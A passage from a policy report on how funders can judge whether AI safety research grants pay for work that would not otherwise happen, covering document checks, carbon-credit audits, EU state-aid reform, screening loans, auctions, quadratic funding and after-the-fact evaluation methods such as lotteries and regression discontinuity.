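| Hiring plans | Whether the company was already recruiting for the project | Rename the posts, or hold them open until the award |
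| Research roadmaps | Whether the project had a date and a place in the queue | Remove it, or move it back a year |
| Bids to other funders | Who else might pay, and what the applicant told them | Omit pending bids, or collect refusals from unsuitable funders |

Orders, reservations and power contracts are the hardest to fake because the supplier also has a copy. With the applicant's permission, an authority could ask the supplier to confirm the date, the quantity and whether the customer can cancel. A large non-refundable deposit is much stronger evidence of the company's intentions than a reservation it can cancel for free.

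Board papers and roadmaps are easier to rewrite, though rewriting a whole series is harder than rewriting one. An authority could ask for every version of the research roadmap from the year before it announced the call. If four successive versions scheduled the sabotage test for March and the fifth, written a week after the announcement, left it out, the company should have to explain why. The reason may be innocent, such as an engineer's departure.

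An authority can compare a grant application with the applicant's applications to other funders and presentations to investors, and look for contradictions. A start-up has reason to tell the authority that it can't proceed without the grant, and to tell investors that nothing will stop it. For a university group or a non-profit, the main doubt is whether someone else would fund the work, so the list of pending bids may be the only one of these records worth requesting.

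These records give stronger evidence against a claim than for it. Suppose 40% of one kind of start-up would not run their project without a grant. Suppose also that 5% of those companies have already reserved the computing time, perhaps by mistake or for other work, compared with 40% of the companies that would go ahead anyway. An official who finds a reservation should lower the estimated chance that the project needs the grant from 40% to about 8%. An official who finds none should raise it only to about 51%, because most companies that would go ahead anyway have not reserved time yet either.

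Even that small gain disappears once applicants learn how the check works. If companies that would go ahead anyway wait until after the award to book, and only 5% of them have a reservation when the authority checks, finding none leaves the chance at 40%. The authority could slow this down by varying the records it requests and asking for ones that predate the announcement of the call, but it could do little about a company that expects a similar call every year.

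A small company of, say, thirty people may settle its research plans in a conversation and have few or no board papers. The only evidence may be its bank balance, its supplier contracts and a few dated emails. If officials treat missing documents as a bad sign, they will favour applicants with lawyers and finance departments, and those applicants are more likely to be able to pay for the work themselves.

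### How often UK authorities fall short

The UK's Subsidy Advice Unit, part of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), reviews authorities' reasoning before they award the largest subsidies. Its advice is not binding. For a June 2026 review of the subsidy regime, the unit counted how often it had named each principle as a key area for improvement in 116 of its reports (CMA, *Appendix E*).

| What the authority had to assess | Share of reports in which it needed improvement |
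|---|---|
| Effects on the market (part of Principle F) | 83% |
| Whether the subsidy is proportionate (Principle B) | 78% |
| Change in behaviour (Principle C), UK government departments | about 30% |
| Change in behaviour (Principle C), other types of authority | about 50–70% |
| Costs the recipient would have met anyway (Principle D) | roughly 20–30% |

Officials seem to find it easier to argue that a subsidy will change something than to show that it is no larger than necessary. This fits the BMW case, where Germany proved the first point but failed to prove the second. It suggests that the funding gap deserves more of officials' attention than whether the subsidy will change the project.

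Among AI funders, AISI is part of a government department, while UKRI is a separate public body and so falls in the group with the higher rate of problems. But most of their AI awards are far too small for the unit to review. The 116 cases are the biggest 4% of the subsidies and schemes on the UK's public database.

The figures also don't measure how many subsidies were deadweight, because the unit judges how well an authority has argued its case, and an authority can argue well for a subsidy that changes nothing. Counting problems also gives a missing document the same weight as a basic misunderstanding. The unit found a weak downward trend in problems between 2023 and 2026, but authorities may be learning either to check claims properly or just to write the assessment.

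### Wind farms that passed the audit

Document checks faced a much harder test in climate policy. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations programme, developers of clean energy projects in poorer countries could earn carbon credits and sell them to polluters in richer ones. Each credit was supposed to represent an emissions cut that would not otherwise have happened, so developers had to show that their projects needed the income from the credits.

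The paperwork closely resembled the European test. A developer had to show that it had considered the credits before it started work. It then usually submitted a calculation in which the project's return without the credits fell below a benchmark. An outside auditor checked the documents before the programme approved the project.

*Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2021) examined 1,350 wind farms in India, some with carbon credits and some without. The researchers looked for farms that had received credits even though developers had built less promising farms in similar circumstances without them. If a less promising farm went ahead without credits, the better one very probably would have too. By this method, at least 52% of the approved credits went to wind farms that developers would very likely have built anyway. The true share could be higher, because the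 method identifies only the clearest cases.

The problem extended beyond Indian wind projects. In *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?* (2016), Cames, Harthan and colleagues judged that 85% of the projects they covered were unlikely to deliver emission cuts that were both additional and correctly measured. Some of those projects may have failed only on measurement, so the figure does not mean that 85% would have gone ahead without credits.

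Audits of carbon-credit projects failed for reasons that an AI funder would recognise. A wind farm's return depends on how much the wind blows, just as a cluster's depends on how many hours customers use, and a modest change in that assumption can affect the projected return more than all the credits do. The developer chose the assumption and also paid the auditor. According to a 2008 US diplomatic cable published by WikiLeaks, an Indian banker said that developers prepared one balance sheet to show the bank that a project was viable without credits, and another to show the carbon programme that it was not.

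Like Bartik's range for American incentives, the 52% figure does not carry over to AI grants, because credits added only a modest amount to what a wind farm earned from electricity. An authority can also employ its own reviewers and ask for the bank's version of the figures. AI claims are harder to check in one respect, though, because an auditor can compare a wind forecast with years of weather records, while nobody has comparable records of demand for a new chip or of the value of a new safety test.

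The researchers' method may be more useful to AI funders than their result. An authority could look for companies with less money and less to gain that have run a similar test at their own expense, instead of reading the thirty-person company's forecasts. Finding two or three would make the director's claim hard to believe, however good the paperwork, while finding none would make it somewhat more credible. The comparison needs no confidential documents, and an applicant cannot fake what other companies have already done.

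### Where the EU's reform stands

The EU is about to ask for less proof when it replaces its General Block Exemption Regulation, which expires on 31 December 2026. The Commission published a draft replacement in February and took comments until 23 April. It planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year, so that it could take effect on 1 January 2027. In late October, The Guild's *Universities call for smarter State aid rules to strengthen Europe’s innovation capacity* (2026) was still urging changes to the draft, so the details could differ in the final version.

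According to Lexxion's *The Draft New GBER*, the draft keeps the first step of the test, which requires a company to apply for aid before it starts the project. A large company that receives aid outside a scheme must also show that the aid makes the project bigger or faster, or draws in more private money. Automatic tax advantages and several listed categories of aid count as having an incentive effect without further proof. The Commission says it has simplified the rules on the incentive effect and the start of work.

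Two other changes would affect AI companies. Governments could treat industrial research and experimental development as a single category, "applied research", which would give companies less reason to describe product development as research. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils overhaul of state aid rules to streamline competition safeguards* reports that some young, innovative firms would no longer be ruled out of research aid for having little capital or spending their cash on product development. This should help some of the applicants that financial health checks tend to exclude.

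The draft also drops a check made after the money is paid. Since 2014, governments have had to evaluate exempted schemes with budgets above €150m a year. The law firm Beauchamps calls this duty a recurring source of compliance costs. Removing it would save officials work, but the sums involved are large. Aid under the exemption came to €60.7bn in 2024, or 36% of all state aid spending, according to ClientEarth's *Revision of the General Block Exemption Regulation* (2026).

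Thorough checks before an award and an evaluation afterwards can each partly make up for the lack of the other. Under the draft, EU rules would require neither, even for a large research scheme for AI companies. The government running the scheme would have to make sure that each company applied before starting work, but it would not have to examine what the companies would have done without the aid, or find out later whether the scheme had changed anything.

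## Can the terms of a grant put off applicants who do not need it?

An authority can attach terms to a grant that are more burdensome for applicants who could fund their work another way than for those who could not. If those terms keep away most applicants who have other options, applying is evidence of need, and the authority has less to check. Economists call this screening. It can work for commercial research, but the most common term, a requirement to pay part of the project's cost, tends to put off the applicants who need the grant.

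### Why paying a share screens the wrong way

Suppose a project costs £1m. Firm A values it at £1.3m, so it would go ahead without a grant. Firm B values it at only £0.7m, so it would not. An authority offers each firm a grant covering 60% of the cost. The grant saves Firm A £0.6m, because it would have spent the full £1m anyway. Firm B would pay £0.4m for a project it values at £0.7m, so it gains £0.3m, half as much as the firm that doesn't need the grant.

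A higher contribution makes the selection worse:

| Own contribution | A's gain | B's gain | Who applies | Total grants | Projects that needed a grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | £1m | £0.7m | Both | £2m | 1 |
| 40% | £0.6m | £0.3m | Both | £1.2m | 1 |
| 65% | £0.35m | £0.05m | Both | £0.7m | 1 |
| 80% | £0.2m | None | A only | £0.2m | 0 |

If the required contribution is above 70%, B would have to pay more than the project is worth to it, so it does not apply. A applies at any contribution below 100%, because even a small grant saves it money.

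As long as both firms apply, A gains £0.3m more than B, which is B's funding gap. A term that puts off A but not B must therefore cost A at least £0.3m more than it costs B. A contribution costs both firms the same, so it can't do this. The bigger the funding gap, the harder it is to find a term that works, and projects with big gaps are often the ones that most need a grant.

Contributions do save public money. In the example, raising the contribution from nothing to 65% cuts the cost of getting B's project from £2m to £0.7m. Contributions also show commitment. A firm that values the project at only £0.1m might accept a full grant and run the project carelessly, but it would not pay £0.4m towards it.

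But safety research can be worth little to the applicant and a lot to the public. Under AIRR's support ratios, small firms pay 30% of the cost of industrial research, so a small firm would pay £0.3m towards a £1m sabotage test. If the test were worth only £0.2m to the firm, it would turn down the grant, even if the test were worth £3m to everyone else.

Finland's innovation agency, Tekes, ran a large programme of this kind. In 2000–2008 it covered 35% of project costs for the average successful applicant (Takalo, Tanayama and Toivanen, 2024, *Welfare Effects of R&D Support Policies*). Of the applicants, 83% had done research and development the year before, compared with 59% of the firms that did not apply. Among successful applicants with cash-flow data, about 62% could have pledged enough cash to cover the whole project.

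Many of these firms could evidently have paid for some research themselves, but the subsidies may still have funded extra work. Takalo and colleagues estimate that support had little effect on whether firms did research, but increased spending by those that did by 30–50%. They also find that subsidies slightly reduced overall welfare once they counted the firms' costs of applying. A long application form is therefore a poor way to deter firms that don't need the grant, because the effort benefits nobody and a small firm may find it harder to spare the staff.

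### A loan for projects that investors turn down

A better term would be a greater burden on the applicants with the best alternatives. Lach, Neeman and Schankerman (2021), in *Government Financing of R&D*, use a model of start-ups with risky projects to look for such a term. Each entrepreneur knows how likely her project is to succeed, as do venture capital firms, which finance start-ups in return for shares. The government does not know this, but it has an unbiased estimate of how much other people would benefit from a success.

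Investors will fund the projects most likely to succeed, and the least likely are not worth public money, so the government wants those in the middle. Let the project cost 1 and pay the entrepreneur *R* if it succeeds. Let σ be the benefit to others, β the factor by which investors' advice raises the chance of success, and 1 + λ the cost to society of each pound of public money. If everyone can observe how hard the entrepreneur works, the government should support projects whose chance of success, *p*, satisfies

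1 / (*R* + σ/(1 + λ)) ≤ *p* < 1 / (β*R*)

Suppose a £1m project pays £4m if it succeeds and is worth a further £4m to others. Investors' advice raises the chance of success by 12%, and each public pound costs society £1.25. The government then wants to fund projects with a chance of success between 13.9% and 22.3%.

A funder cannot identify the entrepreneurs who need its money by offering grants, because every entrepreneur would accept one. Instead, it can offer a loan at a very high interest rate that the entrepreneur repays only if the project succeeds. For example, an entrepreneur might put in £30,000, borrow £970,000 and owe £3.78m on success, which is interest of 290%.

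| Chance of success | Expected gain from a full grant | Expected gain with investors | Expected gain from the loan | Choice if only the loan is on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £400,000 | Investors refuse | −£8,000 | Drops the project |
| 18% | £720,000 | Investors refuse | £9,000 | Takes the loan |
| 40% | £1.6m | £792,000 | £57,000 | Goes to investors |

The loan works because entrepreneurs repay it only if their projects succeed. An entrepreneur with a 40% chance of success therefore expects to repay far more than one with an 18% chance, and the one with the better chance can turn to investors instead. The £30,000 contribution puts off people with hopeless projects, who would otherwise lose nothing by applying. It has to be small, or it would also put off the entrepreneurs the government wants. As the interest rate approaches the project's whole return and the contribution approaches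 zero, the loan comes closer to selecting exactly the right projects.

A loan like this leaves the entrepreneur little reason to work hard. Suppose half of the £1m pays for further development that raises the chance of success from 9% to 18%. If the government cannot see whether she does this work, she can save £500,000 by skipping it. Doing it would raise her expected reward by only about £20,000, because she keeps £218,000 of the £4m if the project succeeds.

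Lach and colleagues therefore add a second contract for cases where effort is hidden. Its lower interest rate gives the entrepreneur more reason to work for success, and it requires her to put in as much of her own money as she can. That contribution reduces the public cost without reducing her reward for success. But this contract also attracts some people who would have done the first stage unaided and do nothing more once they have the money. The high-interest loan remains available for the first stage alone. The best menu never needs more than these two contracts, and under a fairly weak condition it needs only one.

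In simulations with 20 combinations of public benefit and cost of public money, the high-interest loan was the best policy in 17. The results below are for projects whose return to society is twice their private return. They show the net gain to society for each dollar the programme costs:

| Policy | If a public dollar costs society $1.25 | If it costs $2 |
|---|---|---|
| High-interest loan | $2.70 | $1.60 |
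| Subsidy to venture capital firms | $1.16 | $0.35 |
| Grant, with an own contribution | $0.01 | −$0.37 |
| Interest-free loan, with an own contribution | −$0.03 | −$0.39 |

The most common kinds of government support did worst. Lach and colleagues suggest that agencies prefer safe projects because those projects give them successes to show, while the money wasted on projects that investors would have funded remains hidden.

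Grants did better in the other three combinations, where the public benefits were very large and public money was fairly cheap. In those cases, grants pay for many projects that did not need them, but they also bring about so many others that the waste is worth accepting. Anyone who believes that AI safety research has enormous public benefits could therefore reasonably prefer grants.

The model does not fit all AI research. In the model, an entrepreneur uses either investors or the government, never both, but a real start-up often needs further investors, who would dislike a debt that takes almost all the profit. The loan also deters applicants who do not need it only if success brings in money. If the thirty-person company publishes its method for detecting sabotage and gives it away, it may never have to repay the loan, which is then in effect a grant.

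### Which terms would work for AI grants

No trial appears to have tested how the terms of AI grants affect who applies, so the best way to predict a term's effect is to ask who it would burden.

**Repayment on commercial success** would put off a start-up or cloud company that expects good revenue from the project, if it had to repay much more than it received. If it had to repay only the original sum, the grant would be an interest-free loan, which firm A would happily take. The term would have little effect on universities and non-profits, since they seldom sell anything. It would not deter a frontier developer either, because nobody could say how much of a model's revenue came from one safety test.

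Equity stakes work in a similar way. In Lach and colleagues' model, a share of the project's proceeds is equivalent to a loan. In practice, a stake is usually in the whole company, so its cost to the owners depends on what the whole company is worth. A 2% stake in a company worth £50m costs them £1m, which is too much for £400,000 of computing time, while the same stake in a company worth £5m costs £100,000. Asking for equity would put off many start-ups that could raise money elsewhere, but it would also put off a valuable company that needs a grant to justify running a test whose results mainly help its rivals. Funders can't ask universities for equity, because they have no shares to give.

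The UK's Sovereign AI unit typically invests £1–10m in return for shares, and it has made separate "compute agreements" with six other companies, according to EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI*. In a round that has now closed, the unit limited each start-up to 1 million GPU hours, according to its *Procurement* page. At the $4 an hour assumed earlier, that is worth $4m, which is comparable to one of the unit's equity investments.

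Start-ups submitted more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU hours in three months, or roughly 335,000 hours per application, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). This demand does not show that the start-ups would otherwise go without the compute, because companies that would have bought their hours gain the most from getting them free.

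The unit could learn more by letting each start-up choose between paying the market price for compute hours and getting them in return for shares. A company that has money but can't find a supplier would probably pay, and so would get its hours without a subsidy. A company that chose to give up shares would show that it was short of cash, or at least that it did not expect its shares to be worth much.

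**Mandatory publication** costs most to companies that want to keep their results from rivals. Suppose the authority again asks for a 40% contribution, and publication would cost firm A £0.7m in lost advantage and firm B £0.1m. A would gain £0.6m from the grant but lose £0.7m by publishing, so it runs the project privately. B would still be £0.2m better off with the grant, so it applies. If publication would cost A only £0.5m, A applies too, and because it would have run the project anyway, its grant only gets the results published.

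A requirement to publish would not help an authority choose between universities, because they normally publish whether or not they have another funder. It could also deter applicants who would do useful work on dangerous subjects, such as how an AI agent might evade a monitor. An authority could let those applicants report in confidence to government testers instead, though companies that simply want secrecy would ask for the same exception.

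**Open-code requirements** may put off applicants who need the grant more than those who do not. The thirty-person company's method may be its only valuable asset, so it could not afford to give the code away. A frontier developer makes its money from its models and could release a testing tool at little cost. The requirement is safer for universities, or for projects whose code nobody plans to sell. An authority could also ask companies for only enough code to let others repeat the experiment.

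**Access for outside testers** is easy to accept for a company that has no model of its own or already lets government testers in. It is much harder to accept for a developer with secrets to protect or problems to hide. The authority may therefore lose the developers whose models most need outside testing, and it has little reason to think that those who stay need the grant. The term is worth including for the information it provides, but it is a poor test of additionality.

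A grant of time on older or interruptible machines comes closest to deterring only the applicants who do not need it. (The operator of an interruptible machine can take back the time at short notice.) Suppose a project needs 10,000 GPU hours on new chips, which would cost $40,000, and would take four weeks longer on older public machines. If each week of waiting costs a company $15,000 in idle staff, using the free machines would cost it $60,000, so it will buy time on new chips if it can. A university group with no other machine will accept the delay.

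The screen fails when the experiment needs modern equipment. The company's sabotage test on large models may not run on old chips, and engineers who are waiting cost it as much as they would cost a richer company. A rich company may also move routine work onto the free machine to make room on its own chips. The term therefore suits small experiments that can stop and restart, but not the large ones that a start-up is least able to pay for.

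Strict safety terms could also help an authority find the developers that care most about safety, but giving those developers cheaper computing does not always make AI safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which each developer divides its computing between safety and performance. In this model, subsidising a developer usually makes a disaster less likely if it is much more safety-conscious than its rivals, but often makes one more likely if it is only slightly more safety-conscious, because developers may spend part of the subsidy on performance and compete more fiercely. An authority would therefore have to know how large the difference is, and a developer's willingness to accept a few terms is weak evidence of that.

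### Auctions for the smallest grant

An authority could instead have applicants compete for grants by asking for less money. German research programmes have typically paid a fixed share of eligible costs, often half, even when a firm would have accepted less. *How to Allocate R&D (and Other) Subsidies* (Giebe, Grebe and Wolfstetter, 2005) tested auctions in which firms bid down their own subsidies.

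In the experiment, 96 students took part in 78 auctions, with six bidders in each. Bidders needed a subsidy of about 2.4 units on average and could ask for at most about 7.4, and the average bid was about 4. With the same budget, the auctions funded about two more projects out of six than paying every winner the maximum would have.

Officials feared that firms with smaller subsidies would propose worse projects or fail to deliver what they promised. Giebe and colleagues reply that firms can already divert subsidies to other uses, so authorities need monitoring and fines anyway. In a survey of German firms that had applied for subsidies, most were willing to accept such changes, especially small firms and those with little capital.

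The experiment assumed that no project could go ahead without a subsidy, but an authority needs to find out which projects could. In the two-firm example, B needs at least £0.3m, while A would accept £1. A can always underbid B, and the authority then pays for a project that would have happened anyway. The grant is small, but if enough firms like A apply, grants to them can use up the whole budget.

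The terms of a grant do not always put off applicants who do not need it. The US Department of Agriculture pays landowners $1.6–1.8bn a year to take cropland out of production for ten years. It awards the contracts by auction, ranking bids by price and environmental value. *Additionality and Asymmetric Information in Environmental Markets* (Aspelund and Russo, 2024) used satellite images to compare landowners who had just won a contract with those who had just missed one. It found that three-quarters of the winners near the cut-off would have left the land uncropped without the payment.

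The department had tried to prevent this by requiring landowners to have grown crops on the land in at least four years of an earlier period, unless they were renewing a contract. But past behaviour was a poor guide to what they would do next. Bidders asked for an average of $83 per acre a year. If winners near the cut-off received about that much, each additional acre cost about $332 a year ($83 ÷ 0.25).

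Aspelund and Russo also tracked how rejected bidders used their land. Those who had asked for less money were more likely to leave it uncropped even without a contract. They could bid low partly because they were giving up little. Similarly, a laboratory that has already decided to run a test gives up nothing by accepting a grant for it.

Let *B* be the public value of the conserved land, *c* the smallest payment a landowner would accept, and τ(*c*) the share of landowners with that minimum who would not conserve without a contract. The expected net benefit of a contract is then

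*B*τ(*c*) − *c*

For example, suppose a safety test is worth £1m to the public, and 5% of the applicants who would accept £100,000 need a grant to go ahead, compared with 60% of those who would accept no less than £400,000. The expected net benefit of a grant is −£50,000 for the cheaper applicants (£1m × 0.05 − £100,000) and £200,000 for the expensive ones. The authority would like to fund only the expensive applicants, but no auction based on price alone can select them, because the cheaper applicants would also bid higher if higher bids won.

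An auction can do better if it also scores features that applicants can't easily change. For farmland, soil quality helps predict whether the owner would otherwise grow crops. Aspelund and Russo estimate that scoring predicted additionality would add $284m of public benefit per auction to the $126m the existing design achieves. A more sophisticated price auction that ignored additionality would reduce the benefit.

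For AI grants, an authority could divide each bid by the share of similar work that would not happen without a grant. By the rough estimates given earlier, that share is 30% for a start-up's experiment and 60% for a university group's. If the start-up asks for £200,000 and the university £300,000 for equally valuable experiments, the cost per additional experiment is £667,000 for the start-up and £500,000 for the university. The university should win despite its higher bid. But if the university's true share is 40%, its cost rises to £750,000 and the start-up should win. Such an auction therefore needs better estimates than anyone now has.

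The three-quarters figure is for American farmland and should not be applied to AI grants. The danger of choosing the lowest bidder is much more relevant to them, because it arises wherever the applicants who need the least help can accept the smallest grants.

Bids in an auction may not reveal true costs either. In an experiment by Xu, Zhou and Zhu, reported in *A Mechanism Design Approach to Government Funding Allocation in Pharmaceutical R&D*, 396 people played firms with development costs that only they knew. When the funder chose the lowest reported costs first, cautious players distorted their reports. Under more complex rules designed to make honesty the best strategy, reported costs were close to true ones, but the funder did not do significantly better overall. A funder that wants accurate costs for planning later rounds might still prefer the complex rules. But even a true cost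 does not show whether the firm would have paid it without a grant.

### Matching what developers give

Another approach is to let AI developers show which safety projects they value by contributing their own money, and to add public money to their contributions. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes this as part of a compulsory government insurance scheme. Developers would pay fees according to the risk of disaster, and some of the fees would go to safety research through quadratic funding, in which public support depends on both how many contributors a project has and how much they give.

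Under the standard formula, if contributors give *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the project receives

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)²

and public money makes up the difference between this total and the contributions. If one developer gives £100,000, the project gets £100,000 and no public money. If four developers give £25,000 each, it gets £400,000, of which £300,000 is public.

This formula has some value in screening out work that would be funded anyway. A test that helps only one developer's product will attract one contributor and no match, and that developer would probably have paid for it anyway. Research that helps the whole industry can attract several contributors, each of whom has a reason to leave the cost to the others. The public money therefore goes to the kind of work that companies tend to neglect. But the match does not depend on what the companies would have given without it. If the four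 developers had already agreed to fund a £400,000 project together, they can now contribute £100,000 between them and save £300,000.

The formula is also easy to cheat. A developer with £100,000 can divide it among four fake contributors and collect £300,000 of public money, or among ten and collect £900,000. Real contributors can also collude. Suppose two laboratories each plan to spend £50,000 on a project of their own. If each laboratory instead gives £25,000 to its own project and £25,000 to the other's, they spend the same amount, but each project receives £100,000, half of it public money.

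Trout recognises both weaknesses and says the scheme would need basic defences against them. Fake contributors should be fairly easy to exclude if only developers that pay the insurance fee can take part. Collusion is harder to stop because there are few frontier developers, they know each other's research, and they can have honest reasons to support the same projects. Capping the public money for each project would reduce the possible loss, but also reduce support for research that many developers need and none would fund alone.

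## How can an authority find out afterwards whether its grants made a difference?

An authority can compare the applicants it funded with similar applicants it refused. The comparison is most reliable when a lottery decided who won, because then only luck separates the two groups. Comparisons like these, mostly of grants to small businesses and medical researchers, suggest that grants make a big difference to young firms short of money, but much less to larger firms or to researchers who can turn to another funder. Lotteries for AIRR computing time could produce similar evidence for AI, though a single round of 20 awards would give only a rough answer.

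### Lotteries among qualified applicants

Suppose 60 companies pass the quality threshold for free computing time, and the authority picks 20 of them by random ballot. A year later, 19 of the 20 winners have run their projects, and so have 20 of the 40 losers. The award has raised the share of projects that go ahead from 50% to 95%, so about nine of the 20 awards (45%) went to projects that would not otherwise have happened. To make this estimate, the authority needs a list of everyone in the ballot and the same facts about each of them, but it doesn't need to ask anyone what they would have done.

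The estimate is an average for the companies in the ballot. In the cloud call, it would not cover companies whose projects were too immature to qualify for the ballot, though some of them might have depended more on the award.

Evaluators also have to count winners that never use their computing time. Those companies may be in trouble, and leaving them out would make the remaining winners look better than the losers for reasons unrelated to the award. If the offer of computing time raises the share of projects that go ahead by 36 percentage points, and 80% of winners use it, the effect on those winners is 36 ÷ 0.8, or 45 points. This assumes that the offer changed nothing for winners that didn't use it.

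A lottery can still give a misleading result if losing changes what companies do. The UK government planned to put eligible companies that lost the cloud ballot on a reserve list, and might offer them computing time in future rounds. A company that hopes for free computing time later has a reason to postpone a project it would otherwise pay for now. If eight of the 20 losers that would have gone ahead decide to wait, the losers' rate falls from 50% to 30%, and the apparent effect of the award rises from 45 to 65 percentage points. The government could limit this error by telling losers early whether there will be another round, or by checking again once they have stopped waiting.

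Lotteries with different odds, such as those for UKRI's separate pools of reviewers in the open access call, need separate comparisons. Suppose there are two pools of 20 applicants each. In the first, ten win, and 40% of all applicants would go ahead without an award. In the second, two win, and 80% of all applicants would go ahead without an award. Across both pools, about 66% of the losers go ahead, but 47% of the winners would have done so without an award. Comparing all winners with all losers would therefore understate the effect by 19 points. Evaluators can avoid this by comparing winners and losers within each pool and averaging the results.

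### Just above and just below the line

Most authorities rank applications and fund them from the top until the money runs out. Evaluators can then compare the applicants just above the line with those just below it, who were almost as good. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. In simplified form, the estimate comes from the equation

*Y* = α + β*G* + *f*(*R*) + γ*Y*₀ + δ

*Y* is an outcome after the competition, such as the number of patents, and *Y*₀ is the same outcome before it. *G* is 1 for winners and 0 for losers. *R* is the applicant's rank, counted from the line, and *f*(*R*) accounts for better-ranked applicants doing better even without a grant. δ adjusts for differences between competitions. β is the jump at the line after these adjustments, and it estimates the effect of the grant.

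Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, applied this method to more than 4,500 small firms that had sought energy research grants between 1995 and 2013. First-stage awards were worth up to $150,000. Officials ranked the firms in each competition before they knew where the funding cutoff would fall, so they could not easily move a favoured firm above it. An award raised a firm's later patents, weighted by how often other patents cited them, to about 2.5 times what they would have been. Under a different statistical model, the gain was only about 30%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. An award also raised a firm's employment by about 19% and its revenue by about 15%. An earlier version of the research, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), found that an award raised a firm's chance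 of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%.

In 2014 the European Union started a programme modelled on the American one. In *The Causal Effects of R&D Grants*, Santoleri, Mina and colleagues (2022) studied 14,904 applications to it, which led to 719 grants averaging €1.6m. The grants raised citation-weighted patents by 15–31% and the chance of attracting private equity by about 7–12 percentage points. Only about 4% of applicants attracted any private equity.

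The EU gave a certificate, the Seal of Excellence, to firms that deserved a grant but missed out because the budget had run out. It hoped the certificate would help them find money elsewhere, but they did no better than firms without one. An AI authority that runs out of computing time probably can't help good applicants much by certifying their quality.

A small effect at the funding cutoff may mean that rejected applicants found other money. *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) examined all applications for standard research grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2000. A grant worth about $1.7m led to only one additional publication over the next five years, a gain of 7%. Jacob and Lefgren suggest that the effect is small because researchers who are refused one grant can often get another from a competing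 funder.

*Early-career setback and future career impact* offers some support. It compares scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with those who narrowly missed one. Those who missed received on average only $0.29m less from the NIH over the next five years, and there was no gap in the five years after that. If the grants were about as large as those Jacob and Lefgren studied, narrowly missing one cost a scientist roughly a sixth of its value. But the winners also received more from the National Science Foundation, so that agency did not make up the difference.

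The NIH comparison therefore measures what a grant added to a researcher's other options, which is what an authority needs to know to judge whether its own grants matter. Because it does not measure what $1.7m of research achieves, it is not evidence that medical research produces little, or that all the funders could withdraw at once without harm.

The method needs the scores of everyone who applied, including those who were rejected, and enough applicants near the funding cutoff. It measures the grants' effect only for applicants near the cutoff. The best-ranked applicants may have more alternatives than those who barely won, in which case their grants would add less.

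AIRR's rules don't suit the method well. The open access call's three tiers leave few fine distinctions between applicants. In the cloud call, a company could win with a lower score than one that lost, because officials also wanted variety. Evaluators could still use the scores if officials recorded every departure from the ranking, but the lotteries should give cleaner results.

### Comparing changes, and matching similar firms

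Where there is no lottery or clear line, evaluators can compare how much winners and losers changed over the same period. The estimate, called difference-in-differences, is

(winners after − winners before) − (losers after − losers before)

*The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* combines several studies of medical research grants. Over similar periods before and after the funding began, successful applicants went from an average of 15.0 articles to 17.6, and rejected applicants from 11.3 to 12.9. The increases were 2.6 and 1.6, so the estimated effect of the grants is 1.0 article. Comparing only the later figures would give 4.7, because it would include the 3.7-article lead that successful applicants already had.

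Even that figure is right only if the winners would have gained 1.6 articles without grants, like the losers. If they would instead have grown by the same percentage as the losers, about 14%, they would have reached 17.1 articles, and the effect would be only 0.5. Several years of earlier records can show whether the two groups used to change by similar amounts, but not whether they would have continued to. As in the American incentive studies that Bartik reviewed, the estimate is too high when companies apply because they are about to expand.

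For AI grants, the method needs an outcome that has records from before the grant, such as monthly GPU hours or spending on safety research. It would not work for an outcome such as whether a company ran a new sabotage test, which has no earlier value to compare with.

Matching, in which evaluators pair each funded firm with a similar unfunded one, is the weakest of the four methods. *Guidebook for conducting counterfactual impact evaluations of State aid schemes for research* (Czarnitzki, 2023) illustrates the idea with simulated data. The 145 firms with grants spend 6.0% of their sales on R&D, and the 1,055 without grants spend 5.45%. But the firms with grants tend to be larger, and larger firms spend a smaller share of sales on R&D. Among firms with fewer than 20 employees, the gap is nearly two percentage points. The simple comparison misses much of the effect because it compares large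 funded firms with small unfunded ones.

Evaluators usually match firms on many characteristics at once, such as age, industry and earlier patents. They often do this by estimating each firm's probability of getting a grant and pairing funded and unfunded firms with similar probabilities. Matching requires detailed data on firms that never applied, and some funded firms may have no counterpart.

The larger problem is that matching cannot account for differences missing from the data, such as a director's determination to run a sabotage test. If determined directors are more likely to apply and also more likely to run the test without help, matching will overstate the grant's effect. Adding a comparison of changes over time removes the effect of constant differences between firms, but not the effect of a new idea that led one of them to apply. *Additionality or crowding out* combined the two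 methods for French firms and found that R&D subsidies either added nothing to the firms' own spending or partly replaced it.

### Firms short of money gain the most

In Howell's study, an award multiplied the patents of firms no more than two years old by about 12 over the following three years. For older firms the multiple was 1.75, and chance could explain it. The effect on citation-weighted patents also shrank by about 20% with each previous award from the department. In a later summary for the US research organisation NBER, *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell concludes that awards seem to displace private investment at larger firms that win many of them.

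Santoleri and colleagues also found smaller effects at older and larger firms. They had no data on R&D spending, so they could not test directly whether grants replaced firms' own money. Bajgar and Srholec (2025), in *Crowding in or crowding out?*, used such data to compare firms just above and below the cut-off for a Czech programme. They found that each unit of subsidy led to about 2.5 units of additional R&D spending among small and medium-sized firms, but found no evidence of any benefit among firms with 250 or more employees.

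Access to finance seems to explain more of this pattern than firm size does. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, reports stronger effects for firms with tighter financial constraints, and the European grants did more in industries where firms struggle to borrow. A thirty-person AI company with £50m in the bank may respond more like a large firm than a typical small one. Evaluators of AI grants should record how much cash and how many employees each applicant had when it applied, so that they can distinguish the two explanations.

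None of these studies included a company comparable to a frontier developer. The American programme was open only to firms with fewer than 500 employees, and even the large Czech firms were not spending billions on computing time. The results make it more plausible that rich companies need grants less, but they don't show how much less.

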